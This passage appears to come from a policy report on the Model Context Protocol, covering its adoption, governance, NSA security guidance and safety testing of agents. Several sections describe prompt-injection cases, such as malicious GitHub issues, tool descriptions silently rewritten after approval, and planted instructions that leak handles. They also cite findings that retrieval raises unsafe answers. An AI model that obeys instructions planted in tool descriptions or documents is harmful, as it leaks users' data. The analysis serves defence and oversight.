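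Other measures are much smaller. Digital Applied (2026) counted 9,652 servers in the official registry in May 2026, though companies also run private servers that no registry lists. Claude's directory had over 950 in July, and Anthropic says millions of people use them every day. Figures on actual use are rare, but the monitoring company Honeycomb reported in the July release post that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries.

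Surveys of companies give different estimates of how much MCP is used in production. Digital Applied cites one by Stacklok in which 41% of software organisations had MCP servers in limited or broad production. Forkast reports that 86% of use was still experimentation or local development, with 9% in production without proper governance and 5% in governed production across an enterprise. The gap could exist because the surveys asked different groups or defined production differently. If Forkast's figures are right, most MCP use has yet to reach settings where a mistake does serious harm, which would support Kapoor and colleagues' point that adoption lags behind invention.

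### How many servers run old versions

Download figures also don't show which revision a server uses, and nobody seems to have published a count. Indirect evidence suggests a long period of overlap between revisions. According to the note accompanying the release candidate, reproduced in a tracker called *MCP*, the previous version might stay in use for an undetermined time. Even Anthropic, which invented the protocol, was still rolling out support in Claude on the day of the July release. A later post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog describes the official Ruby SDK as passing its tests on two scored versions of the specification.

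The clearest example is the original HTTP transport. The maintainers replaced it in March 2025, but in July 2026 they gave developers another year to stop using it, presumably because some had not yet switched.

Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* reports that cloud platforms and tool vendors shipped working versions of stateless MCP within days, which it calls unusually fast for an open standard. Most of these companies sell MCP infrastructure, so they had a commercial reason to move quickly. The Foundation advises organisations that control both clients and servers to update their clients first, because a new client can still support old servers.

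A company may therefore install an up-to-date assistant and still connect it to servers that follow the 2025 authorization rules, or none. Zuplo, which sells software for managing APIs, found in its survey that a quarter of MCP servers had no authentication. An official who asks whether a product "supports MCP" learns very little without also asking which revision the server follows and which of the optional protections it uses.

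Researchers could measure at least part of the lag by sending a `server/discover` request to every public server in the registry. The July revision requires servers to answer this request with the versions they support, and older servers would not recognise it. The resulting count would be rough and would miss servers inside company networks.

### The case for doing without MCP

In 2026 some developers argued that agents don't need MCP because they can use the same command-line programs that people do. Models' training data includes many examples of these programs. To list open bug reports, for example, an agent can run a short command, looking it up in the program's help text if necessary.

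The main complaint about MCP is that tool descriptions take up too much of the context window. Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* lists higher context window use among the protocol's reported downsides. Suppose an assistant connects to 10 servers with 20 tools each, and each description takes 150 tokens. The model then receives 30,000 tokens of descriptions before the employee's request. The haulage task used three tools over four runs of the model, so the company would pay for 120,000 tokens of descriptions, before any discount for repeated text.

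Instruction files are the other proposed replacement. These files, often called skills, explain how to do a particular job, and the agent opens one only when it needs it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) release notes describe a feature that lets a user demonstrate a task once and turns the demonstration into a skill. (The same notes list "plugins" among the tools that can be combined with it, so at least the word has survived.)

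MCP's supporters can answer the complaint about space by pointing out that the protocol doesn't require clients to load every tool description at the start, as early clients usually did. The architecture documentation recommends progressive discovery, in which the client loads a tool's description only when the model needs it. Under the July revision, servers should also list their tools in a fixed order, which makes it easier for model vendors to reuse earlier computation and charge less. In another approach, which Zuplo credits to Cloudflare and calls Code Mode, the model writes a short program that calls the tools, and only the final result has to enter the context window.

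A harder objection is that the 500-connector calculation assumes connectors take a lot of work because people write them. If an agent can read a service's documentation and write its own connector in a few minutes, a shared standard saves less work. In Zuplo's survey, 58% of MCP builders were wrapping APIs that already existed, which gives this objection some support.

MCP's remaining advantage is control over access. A command-line agent needs a computer where it can run commands, with the right programs installed and the user's credentials stored. A programmer has all of that, but an accountant using an assistant in a web browser usually doesn't. A command can also do anything the user's account allows, and one line may both read a file and delete it. With MCP, the company can grant a read-only token, and its gateway can check each call by name. An instruction file grants no access, so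 an agent with a guide to the payroll system still needs a way to log in.

The critics are probably right about a programmer working alone on a laptop. But in an organisation that has to control what hundreds of employees' assistants can reach, MCP saves people from repeating the same work for each tool. Many agents will use both MCP and the command line, and a rule that applied only to MCP connections would not cover an agent that deleted a file from the command line instead.

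## How the Model Context Protocol makes and changes its own rules

On 11 March 2026 Peter Alexander, one of the engineers in charge of MCP, proposed removing sessions from the protocol. The change became final 139 days later, on 28 July. Scheduled reviews of EU digital laws are typically three or five years apart. A private body this quick may have solved the pacing problem for its own protocol, but nobody has to follow its rules, and the people who write them answer to very few others.

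### Who decides

MCP moved from Anthropic to the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts many shared software projects. Contributors keep the copyright in their work but release it under an open licence. This licence would let other companies copy the specification and develop it separately if they lost confidence in the people running MCP.

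Eight Core Maintainers decide what goes into the specification and meet every two weeks. Two of them are also Lead Maintainers, who can veto any decision and can appoint or remove the others (Model Context Protocol governance rules). Seats belong to individuals, not companies. The Model Context Protocol proposal that set up this system in July 2025 lists, among its reasons, preventing capture by any single organisation.

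Both Lead Maintainers nevertheless come from Anthropic. David Soria Parra co-developed the protocol there, and Den Delimarsky was working there when he took the post in April 2026. The announcement of his promotion also named Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services a Core Maintainer (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The official list of maintainers doesn't include employers, so an outsider who wants to check the balance between companies has to look up each person.

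Only a Lead Maintainer can propose an amendment to the governance rules. The amendment then needs a comment period of at least five days, the votes of two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and the approval of the Linux Foundation's legal entity. The other six Core Maintainers therefore can't call a vote on limiting the leads' powers. Other companies influence the protocol, and Google's *Scaling AI agent infrastructure with the MCP stateless updates* describes the company's part in designing one of the July changes. But if the leads used their veto badly, the surest remedy would be to copy the specification and develop it separately.

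### How the maintainers removed sessions

Since July 2025 anyone has been able to propose a change through a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a public document that explains the change and the reasons for it (Model Context Protocol (2025)). Under the protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal needs a sponsor, either a working group or the Core Maintainers, and goes dormant after 180 days without one. The Core Maintainers then accept a sponsored proposal, reject it or send it back. An accepted proposal becomes final once its authors have finished the specification text and a working example.

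Making MCP stateless took several proposals. SEP-2575 removed the opening handshake, and Alexander's SEP-2567 removed the sessions themselves.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 June 2025 | Date of the handshake proposal in the official index |
| 19 December 2025 | The working group on transports publishes its plan |
| 11 March 2026 | Alexander proposes removing sessions |
| 21 May 2026 | The maintainers lock the release candidate |
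| 28 July 2026 | The final specification appears |

The 139 days are therefore a slightly flattering figure, since the wider project took more than thirteen months.

Alexander (2026) argued in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* that sessions had never had a consistent meaning. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one open from launch until the user quit. A server that stored a shopping basket in the session could lose it before the next call in ChatGPT, and share it between unrelated conversations in a desktop application. Session logs would have been poor records even while sessions existed, since each ChatGPT log would have covered only one call.

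The obvious objection to removing session numbers was that it would break existing servers. Alexander responded by surveying 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers, using a language model to sort them by how they used session numbers. In 90.0%, the application did not refer to them, and another 6.3% contained only routine setup code. The remaining 3.7% used them for something that needed a replacement. Few legislators get an estimate like this before changing a rule. But the sample left out private servers, and it counted every server equally, regardless of how many people used it.

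Alexander wanted the change to take effect without a deprecation period. Supporting both systems for a while would have delayed one of the main benefits, because an application can safely reuse a saved list of tools only if no server is allowed to vary that list by session. Servers that needed sessions could stay on the old revision, and applications that supported both revisions could still connect to them.

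The maintainers then gave developers ten weeks to test the locked text against real workloads. GitHub's server supported the new revision before the official release (GitHub, 2026), and the four main SDKs supported it on release day.

Alexander both wrote and sponsored his proposal, although the sponsor is supposed to review a proposal before the Core Maintainers do. Delimarsky also sponsored his own proposal for a deprecation policy. Their colleagues still had to approve both proposals, and the public could comment on the texts, but a government agency would normally want someone other than the author to do the first review.

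### Three rules for later changes

The July release also added rules meant to make another abrupt change less likely. *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (Delimarsky, 2026) gives every feature one of three states. An active feature has no planned removal. A deprecated feature still works, but new products should not adopt it. The maintainers must have published a way to migrate from it or stated that none is needed. A removed feature is absent from the next revision, but its description stays in older ones.

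The twelve-month minimum between deprecation and removal runs from the release of the revision that first marks the feature as deprecated. The maintainers can shorten this to ninety days if the feature can't be fixed in place and either attackers are exploiting it or someone has published a security advisory about it. They considered longer periods but were reluctant to commit to them in such a fast-moving field, and large companies had complained about having to support old versions indefinitely.

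In November 2026 the maintainers also scheduled releases for the last Tuesday of March and September (Model Context Protocol blog). They had deprecated roots, sampling and logging on 28 July 2026, so these features cannot be removed in the March 2027 revision because the required twelve months will not have passed. The earliest they can be removed is 28 September 2027, fourteen months after the deprecation. If the policy had applied to sessions, developers would have had the same fourteen months.

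The maintainers' documents are not fully consistent about the policy. In their May announcement, the maintainers promised that removing any of these three features would take a separate proposal, but Delimarsky's final text lets the Core Maintainers remove them without one. His text also allows them to remove the original HTTP transport three months after the policy became final, while the Model Context Protocol release post gives developers a year.

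Under the second rule, new capabilities can start as optional extensions, which have their own maintainers and version numbers. An application and a server use an extension only if both support it. Support for long-running tasks moved from the main specification to an extension after developers' experience showed that the design needed rework. A draft extension for transferring files, published in November 2026, has no reference implementation yet because the maintainers expect much of it to change.

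Extensions let developers experiment without breaking other people's products, but they also make some protections optional. For example, enterprise-managed authorization lets a company control its agents' access through the same login system it uses for employees' accounts. Because it is an extension, a procurement officer who wants it has to ask for it by name.

The third rule requires a conformance test before most changes to the protocol can become final. According to the proposal behind the rule, each SDK team may translate the specification's English into code slightly differently. Angie Jones, a vice president of the Agentic AI Foundation, adds in *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026) that without tests a standard can slowly become tied to whatever its largest implementation does. An SDK must pass all the tests to get the top rating and 80% to get the second-highest.

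A test can easily check that a server rejects a request whose header names `search_files` while its content names `delete_file`, but not whether the company running the server reads its logs or whether an employee approves every request without looking.

### What the maintainers cannot do

The maintainers have some influence over SDK teams because a team can lose its top rating. The teams must mark deprecated features in their code, and should make programs that use those features display a warning. Developers who update the SDK will probably see the warning, but those who never update it, or who wrote a server without an SDK, may not. The maintainers have no inspectors or fines to enforce their rules.

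The deprecation policy also covers only the protocol, not the tools that companies offer through it. Nwodo (2026), in *MCP Just Handed You a Deprecation Policy. Steal It*, describes the failure she sees most often in older installations. Somebody adds a better version of a tool but leaves the old one running to avoid breaking anything. Agents keep calling the old one, which returns slightly wrong results, and a customer is the first to notice. She has never met a company that retires its internal tools as carefully as MCP now retires protocol features. Her evidence is her own experience, but the failure is plausible. In the haulage example, an old search tool might still be returning last year's contracts.

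People outside the industry have little say in MCP's rules. Anyone may submit or comment on a proposal, and maintainers must record their decisions and reasons on a chat server, which is more openness than many companies offer. But the Lead Maintainers choose who makes the decisions, and an employee whose personnel file leaks through a badly protected server has no vote on the maintainers and no right of appeal. By contrast, courts can review a public regulator's decisions, and elected politicians can replace its leaders.

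### Missing audit records

In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) compared the specifications of five protocols against six governance requirements. By governance they mean only how a group of agents makes a decision together, such as when five agents judge whether a software design meets security rules. The requirements are membership, structured deliberation, voting, preserving dissent, passing decisions to a human, and an audit record that lets someone reconstruct the decision. A protocol got two points for each requirement its specification fully met, one for partial coverage and none for no coverage.

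| Protocol | Main purpose | Score out of 12 | Partly covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Giving agents tools and data | 1 | Audit |
| A2A | Delegating tasks between agents | 1 | Membership |
| ACP | Structured messages and negotiation | 2 | Membership, deliberation |
| ANP | Routing messages between agents | 0 | None |
| ERC-8004 | Recording identity and reputation | 2 | Membership, audit |

The low scores are not a serious criticism in themselves. MCP connects an assistant to a file server, and that connection has no obvious need for voting. Kang and Diponegoro conclude that group decisions need a separate layer above today's protocols. The scoring also involves judgement. A2A scored zero for audit even though it has an extension that gives related events a shared identifier. MCP scored a point partly for its sessions, which the maintainers removed the following month.

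Two of the six requirements matter even for a single agent. Kang and Diponegoro gave MCP no credit for human oversight despite its elicitation feature, because the protocol doesn't specify when a decision must go to a person. They also found no tamper-evident log. Companies can add both themselves, but their versions may be incompatible.

Kapil Duraphe, a software engineer, made a similar complaint about audit in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, published in September 2026 on the website of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He calls the new enterprise-managed authorization a real improvement because it lets a company grant and revoke its agents' access centrally, but objects that MCP has no built-in standard for tracing and logging. He writes that most companies assume they could find out what an agent did and who authorised it, until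 an incident forces them to look.

The July revision contains one piece of such a standard. It sets the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier, so that a company can follow one request from the assistant through the MCP server to whatever the server calls next (Model Context Protocol release-candidate post). It doesn't require anyone to keep the records. The maintainers recommend OpenTelemetry, a widely used set of monitoring tools, in place of MCP's deprecated logging feature.

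Their choice implies that record-keeping is the job of whoever builds and runs the system. Jones defends this view, arguing that monitoring belongs with the tools engineering teams already use and that MCP would become harder to implement if it tried to cover every concern related to agents. Another article from the Agentic AI Foundation warns that companies which neglect their own governance will end up with a system that grows easily but "audits poorly".

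Jones is probably right about finding software faults, since engineers already have good tools for that and a second logging system would mostly get in their way. Her argument is weaker when an incident involves several companies. Suppose an injected instruction makes the office assistant send the haulage contract to a stranger through another firm's email server. The employer discovers this after three weeks, but the email firm deletes its logs after one, so half of the trace is gone and a shared trace identifier is no use. MCP's maintainers could recommend a common record format, but only a contract or a law could require both firms to keep the records long enough.

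### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes a way to combine the speed of private regulation with public control. Governments would set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

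A legislature might, for example, require companies to be able to show within three days what an agent did to a customer's account and who authorised it. A licensed regulator could turn this into detailed requirements for MCP, such as which fields to record and how long to keep them. It could revise those requirements after each March and September release without a change in the law. Unlike MCP's maintainers, the regulator could also put real pressure on a company that stayed on an unprotected old revision, because operating without a regulator's approval would be illegal.

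The main objection is that industry could capture the regulators, because companies that choose and pay their own regulator have a reason to prefer a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many top-rated securities later failed. MCP's maintainers would be poor candidates for a licence because some of them work for the companies they would have to supervise.

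Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results. But the government would need considerable expertise to check them, and its lack of expertise is one reason for their proposal. Some duties are also easier to check than others. An official could test the three-day rule by picking fifty past actions and asking the company to account for them. Serious accidents are much harder to judge by, because they may be so rare that a lax regulator's record looks as good as a strict one's for years.

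## The NSA's security guidance on the Model Context Protocol

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has the kind of technical expertise a government would need to check the work of private regulators. It intercepts foreign communications and advises on protecting American defence and national security systems. Its AI security centre published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a seventeen-page information sheet, on 20 May 2026. The protocol's maintainers locked the text of their largest revision the next day and released the final version on 28 July.

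The NSA (2026) said in its press release that it had designed the guidance to remain relevant as the protocol evolved, a claim that was tested unusually soon.

### Three security failures from 2025

GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, offers an MCP server that lets agents work with its projects. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how a stranger could post a problem report containing malicious instructions on a public project. An agent that read the report might publish material from the developer's private projects. The NSA blames the access that users had given the server, which covered all their projects instead of only the one they were working on. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the server's code had no flaw. Developers could have stopped the attack by checking each action, but the researchers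 suspected that many had chosen "always allow".

The second case involved an assistant connected to two MCP servers. One was a trusted server for WhatsApp, and the other belonged to the attacker. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates how the attacker's server could use the description of one of its tools to obtain the user's message history without breaking WhatsApp's encryption. The description was harmless when the user installed the server, but after the user had started using it, the attacker changed the description to include an instruction to the assistant.

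The third was an ordinary software bug. Developers use a program called MCP Inspector to test their servers, and a flaw in it, catalogued as CVE-2025-49596, let attackers run commands on the developer's computer. TechInformed reports that the flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity and came from missing authentication between two parts of the program. Developers could fix it by updating to version 0.14.1.

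### Tools that change after approval

Updating does not protect users in the WhatsApp case, because the attack was itself an update. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull. It works because the model may follow a tool's description like any other instruction in its context window. According to Waxell's *MCP Rug Pull Attack* (2026), most clients check a tool once, at installation, and give no new warning when its description changes.

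Suppose the company approves the office assistant's email tool on Monday, when its description is "Send an email". By Thursday the description also includes an instruction to attach the latest contract to every message. No employee sees the new text, and every call still goes to an approved tool on an approved server. DZone reports that Microsoft's security team described the same pattern in June 2026, with no alarm going off because each request looked normal.

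Any change can create this risk, because an approval applies only to the text someone read. Most later changes are innocent. A server's owner may reword a description because models keep misusing the tool, and the NSA notes that servers can make small improvements continually in the background. Forbidding changes would stop rug pulls, but it would also stop owners from correcting mistakes. A government that approves an AI product faces the same difficulty when the vendor updates it every week.

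One remedy is to compare digests. A digest, or hash, is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if even one character of the text changes. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026) describes a proposal, SEP-1766, that would have servers publish a digest for every tool so that clients could detect changes. The proposal was still open on 1 May 2026.

Digests detect a change without showing whether it is malicious. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* gives the example of a routine update from version 1.4.2 to 1.5.0 in which the maintainer rewords three descriptions. The detector raises three alarms, just as it would for an attack. If a company has ten servers and each gets an update like this every month, somebody has to read thirty changed descriptions a month. After a few months, that person may well approve them without reading them.

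A digest of the description also misses changes in the program behind it. Waxell, which has a commercial interest in the subject, cites a malicious package called postmark-mcp that secretly copied users' outgoing emails to an attacker for weeks in September 2025. A server can do that without changing its tool's description. A company that runs the server itself could compare digests of the whole program, but it usually can't inspect a program on someone else's machine.

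### Surveys of deployed servers

Most of the figures on MCP security come from companies that sell protection and therefore have a reason to make the problem look large. Their samples also differ too much to combine into a single estimate.

*MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a September study by OX Security. The company collected 15,465 servers from three public registries and examined their 5,095 distinct hostnames (internet addresses written in words). Nearly 16% of the hostnames led to machines outside the United States, including some in Russia and China. These locations matter to an American company that must keep its data in the country, but they aren't security flaws, and a German company might prefer a server outside the United States.

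More worryingly, the study also found that over 2% of the hostnames, or more than a hundred, no longer led anywhere, and some were for sale. A criminal who bought one could impersonate the server that used to be there. This is another way for something to change after approval, and it can happen once the original owner stops paying for the address. The study covered public listings, so it didn't measure how many people still used those servers or how safe private ones are.

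OX also tested Claude Code with Haiku 3.5, an older and smaller model. A malicious server requested a harmless file, and the user approved the request with "always allow". The server then requested a sensitive file and received it without another approval prompt. Anthropic replied that this was the documented behaviour of the setting. The test did not measure how many users choose "always allow".

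In June 2025 Backslash Security analysed about 7,000 MCP servers. It found hundreds that anyone on the same local network could reach, and around 70 (1%) with severe flaws. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) cites a Censys scan that found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet in late April 2026. These exposed services are not necessarily insecure. A travel company's server, for instance, has to be reachable so that customers' assistants can book flights.

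The largest and most disputed figure comes from OX, which claimed in April 2026 that a design decision in Anthropic's official software development kits left up to 200,000 installations open to attackers running their own commands. Muncaster reports that the same study counted just over 7,000 publicly accessible servers, so the higher figure should not be read as a count of exposed machines. Anthropic said the behaviour was expected and left other developers to protect their own projects.

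Researchers at Akamai looked closely at a few servers instead and found vulnerabilities, including one with the maximum severity score of 10, in three popular servers that connect agents to databases. The causes were missing authentication, a server giving data to anyone who asked, and a failure to check text before using it in a database command. Web developers made all these mistakes long before MCP existed.

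### The NSA's eight concerns

The NSA mainly argues that MCP spread faster than its security model developed. The agency compares MCP to early web protocols, which also left much to implementers. It cites incidents and laboratory demonstrations rather than adoption figures, but the claim fits the protocol's history, since the first revision left authorization to each developer.

The first concern is access control. MCP did not define how to connect a session to a person's identity, and many implementations that checked identity still did not distinguish permission to read from permission to delete. Another concern is tokens and sessions. The protocol did not require tokens to expire, and it did not specify how companies should revoke them, so a stolen token might keep working.

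The NSA also criticises weak approval procedures, including the silent changes described above. It quotes the maintainers' admission that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". A related concern is that many implementations kept no audit logs or recorded only basic operating data, which leaves investigators with little to examine after an incident.

Two of the NSA's concerns are about how software interprets messages. The first involves serialization, the step in which programs convert structured data into text to send it. The text may contain hidden code or instructions that the receiving system carries out. The second is that implementations behave inconsistently. In the NSA's example, one AI travel agent connects a request with an earlier email about holiday plans, while another treats it as new. An attacker could exploit this by planting the earlier context.

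The remaining concerns are misconfiguration and overload. A developer might set up a weather server without restrictions and later reuse it to process sensitive data about people at a location. An attacker might also overload a server with legitimate but extremely demanding requests, which are hard to tell apart from heavy normal use.

The NSA adds a broader criticism, that MCP reverses the usual relationship between clients and servers. This wording is loose, because in an ordinary tool call the client makes a request and the server answers, as on the web. Unusually, though, MCP servers could also send their own requests, such as a question for the user or a prompt for the host's model to write something.

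### The nine recommendations

The NSA advises organisations to do the following:

1. Choose MCP projects that someone still maintains, and audit their code.
2. Keep tools and data in separate zones, so that a public weather tool cannot reach health records.
3. Check every input to a tool against its expected format, range and context.
4. Run tools in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what they can reach.
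5. Sign messages and give them an expiry time, so that nobody can alter or replay them unnoticed.
6. Treat each tool's output as untrusted before passing it to the next tool.
7. Log every tool call with its exact inputs and the identities involved.
8. Keep an inventory of MCP software and its versions, and fix known flaws.
9. Scan the network for unprotected or unauthorised servers.

An organisation can follow most of this with software it already has. For example, a filtering proxy can stop the office assistant from sending anything to an address outside an approved list, whatever the model outputs. This limit works even if the company never discovers that a tool's description has changed. Signing is harder because MCP had no built-in method for it, so the two sides would have to agree on one first.

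For guidance on agents in general, the NSA refers readers to *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which Australia's national cyber security centre published in April 2026. Because the advice on MCP is in a separate document, the NSA can update it for a new version of the protocol without asking the Australian centre to revise its own guidance.

### The sheet and the July revision

The NSA based its analysis on revision 2025-11-25 and cites four of that revision's pages. One covers the connection lifecycle, including the opening handshake that the maintainers removed in July. The table below compares the agency's concerns with the new revision and splits some concerns where the results differ.

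| The NSA's concern | What the July 2026 revision does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing connects a session to a person | Removes sessions and leaves servers to protect any state they keep | Moved to each server |
| Access control is optional | Still only recommends authorization for servers that use HTTP | Left alone |
| Servers make requests of clients | Allows this only while the server is handling a client's request | Mostly resolved |
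| Token rules are incomplete | Adds checks on who issued a login, but no compulsory token lifetime | Partly resolved |
| Serialized data may hide code or instructions | Adds safety rules for tool schemas, but cannot make text harmless | Mostly left alone |
| Approved tools change silently | Requires no new approval | Left alone |
| MCP does not isolate tasks or data | Leaves sandboxing to developers, as a recommendation | Left alone |
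| Implementations behave inconsistently | Tests official software kits, but not how models interpret requests | Partly resolved |
| Audit logs are poor or missing | Standardises trace fields and deprecates MCP's own logging feature | Moved to operators |
| Attackers can overload servers | Adds an optional extension for long-running tasks | Left alone, with a new way to do it |

The protocol no longer has sessions, but it still matters who is making each request. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that the user's token now travels with every request, so any gateway can check it without knowing about earlier requests. This helps only where a company uses authorization. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) still says HTTP servers "SHOULD" follow the authorization rules, which lets developers decline for a good reason. It also warns that the names clients give for themselves are unverified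 and that nobody should rely on them for security decisions.

The maintainers did more to fix the reversed relationship, in which servers put questions to users, than to fix the other problems. The release candidate requires servers to ask questions only while handling a request, which earlier revisions had only recommended (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A dishonest server can still ask a misleading question during a genuine request, so users have to read what they approve.

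The NSA's criticism of token reuse was a little harsh even in May, because the rule tying each token to one server dated from mid-2025, as *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* notes. But a thief could still use a stolen payroll token repeatedly at the payroll server until it expired. The July revision also bars a client from reusing its registration with one login service at another.

The revision does not make clients ask for approval again when an approved tool changes. The closest feature in the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the official list of changes, is an optional notification that a server's tool list has changed, which an attacker has no reason to send. The revision also recommends that servers list their tools in a fixed order, which may make it easier for clients to compare one list with the next.

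The maintainers were aware of the wider problem. In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog listed five open proposals for new tool labels or closely related features. GitHub and OpenAI wrote one of them together, on trust and sensitive data, after finding gaps while using MCP in their own products. None of the five appears in the July list of changes. An MCP working group is also developing interceptors, programs that could inspect messages in transit and enforce security decisions.

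The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires applications with one-click installation to show the exact command that will run and get the user's consent. This approval happens at installation. The document still only recommends running the resulting server in a sandbox, which would continue to offer protection after a malicious update.

The NSA also warned that MCP doesn't ensure that a repeated request is harmless, a smaller issue that may have got worse. Until July, a client could sometimes resume a broken connection and collect the missing result. Now it has to send the call again under a new number. If the office assistant loses its connection just after the server emails Priya, the second call may send her the same email again. A repeated payment would be more serious. Server developers can prevent this by giving each job its own identifier and refusing to perform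 it twice, but the protocol leaves that to them.

### Risks that security researchers see in the revision

Backslash Security argues that attackers who used to steal session numbers will now steal handles, the identifiers (such as basket numbers) that replaced them. Kale warns that because the model can see handles, an instruction planted in a support ticket could make it reveal a valid one to an attacker.

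The Model Context Protocol maintainers' guidance forbids servers from accepting a handle as proof of identity and recommends linking each handle to the user who received it. If a server follows this guidance, a stolen handle should be useless. The guidance doesn't help if the planted instruction makes the user's own assistant misuse the handle, because that request carries the user's identity.

A similar problem arises when a server asks for confirmation. Suppose it asks "Delete 3 files?" and sends the client a record of which files it means, which the client returns with the user's answer. An attacker who could alter the record might get the server to delete three other files after the user said yes. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, in *The New MCP Specification*, point out that the maintainers tell developers to verify such records but provide no standard way to do so. In the Model Context Protocol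 post's illustrative example, the record is ordinary text in a reversible encoding, with no visible signature that would reveal a change.

Zavodchik and colleagues, who work for Akamai, also describe risks in how the revision labels requests. Clients can attach their own metadata, including a false claim to be an administrator, and a server might accept the claim without checking it. Developers can also copy a tool's inputs into message headers to help gateways route requests. If the personnel assistant's developers did this with employees' names, the names could end up in the logs of every system the request passes through.

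MCP Apps, an extension that lets servers display interactive panels inside an AI application, has another old web problem. An attacker might save malicious code in a document, and the code could run when someone else opens the document in a panel. The application has to isolate the panel from everything around it, but the code could still show a fake login form or steal whatever the panel displays. Applications can review a panel's design before showing it, but the review may miss text that an attacker adds later, so here too the user may see something different from the approved version.

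Long-running tasks create a new way to overload a server, because a client can start a computationally heavy job with one short message and disconnect while the server keeps working. Mindgard (2026) describes how clients receive a task number and check back until the job is done, so servers also have to make sure nobody can collect another person's results. The maintainers removed the command that listed all tasks because, without sessions, they could not safely limit it to one user.

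Akamai sells protection against these attacks, and its researchers published their analysis before the revision was final. They described what could go wrong and had no record of attacks on finished systems. They were too generous in listing weak authentication among the risks that the revision eliminates, since servers may still run without any authentication. Akamai's Maxim Zavodchik told SecurityWeek that critical security boundaries now depend entirely on how developers build their systems. This is slightly too strong, because the protocol still has compulsory rules, but he is right that more now depends on developers.

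### How well the guidance has aged

There is a good case that the July revision made the sheet partly obsolete. The NSA's most distinctive complaint, about servers making requests of clients, was mostly out of date for new systems within ten weeks. A company that used the sheet in August to check a server built for the July revision would have looked for session controls that no longer existed and found no guidance on handles or MCP Apps.

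The NSA could have anticipated at least part of this. The maintainers' plan to drop sessions had been public since December 2025, five months before the sheet came out. The sheet would have been more useful with one more paragraph explaining that sessions were likely to disappear and that servers would have to protect whatever replaced them.

There were also good reasons not to write the sheet for a draft specification. The maintainers could still have changed the draft and, more importantly, the sheet described the systems that organisations had. On the day of the July release, the Agentic AI Foundation said that most enterprises were running version 2025-11-25. The new specification did not make those systems safer, and some will probably use sessions for years.

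The recommendations have held up much better than the description of the problem. None of the nine became wrong in July, and two became more useful. The advice to check every input in context applies to handles, because they reach a server as ordinary tool inputs. Signing messages, as the guidance recommends, would protect the record of which three files to delete. Only the scanning advice might need practical changes, because a scanner that finds servers by attempting the old handshake could miss new ones.

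One would expect this if the advice rests on older principles. On the dangers of serialized data, the NSA cites a 2017 warning from OWASP, a web security non-profit, written seven years before MCP existed. The flaws that Akamai found in database servers also fit this explanation. Developers repeated familiar mistakes in new software, and known remedies would have prevented them.

General advice helps less if the reader doesn't know how to apply it. A developer told to check every input may confirm that a handle has the right number of characters without checking which user it belongs to. The maintainers' security page is more useful because it explains exactly how to connect a handle to a user. The maintainers revised the page for the new protocol and kept the older advice on sessions for people who still need it. But they cannot force anyone to read it, and a defence contractor is more likely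 to act on a document from the NSA.

Keeping such documents current takes regular work. The NSA also cites a paper on MCP security from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. After the release candidate appeared, imolloy posted a public list, *Update MCP Security Whitepaper for 2026-07-28*, of fourteen updates that the coalition's paper needed, from sessions and login checks to error codes. Readers of that paper can therefore find out which parts are out of date. The NSA sheet has a version number, 1.0, and an email address for feedback. In September, six weeks after the revision became final, Kale still referred to the guidance from May.

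## Safety tests of systems whose parts keep changing

The NSA's guidance is about how to build and run a system. A safety test measures how a finished system behaves, usually by giving it hundreds or thousands of requests and counting the bad responses. Strictly speaking, the result applies only to the combination the testers used: one version of a model, with one set of instructions, tools and documents, run by one scaffold.

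Suppose testers give the office assistant 500 requests that it should refuse, such as forwarding a colleague's sick notes to a stranger, and it refuses 495 of them. The developer then replaces the search method. The 99% score applies to a version no longer in use, so anyone who still relies on it is assuming that the new search method doesn't affect safety. Researchers have tested this kind of assumption by keeping the model the same and changing what surrounds it.

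### Safe models with safe documents

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested whether retrieval makes models safer, as one might expect since their answers should then come from documents that somebody has chosen. They asked each of eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, once without documents and once with the five best-matching Wikipedia paragraphs, which a keyword-based retriever selected. Another model, Llama Guard 2, then classified the answers as safe or unsafe.

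Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe answers with retrieval. The share of unsafe answers from Meta's Llama 3 8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, or from about 17 answers to about 514. The number of risk categories in which it gave unsafe answers rose from seven to all sixteen.

Wikipedia contains some dangerous information, but only 5.3% of the retrieved sets included a harmful answer. An and colleagues therefore calculated the rates separately for safe and unsafe sets.

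| Model | Unsafe answers without documents | With five safe paragraphs | With at least one unsafe paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
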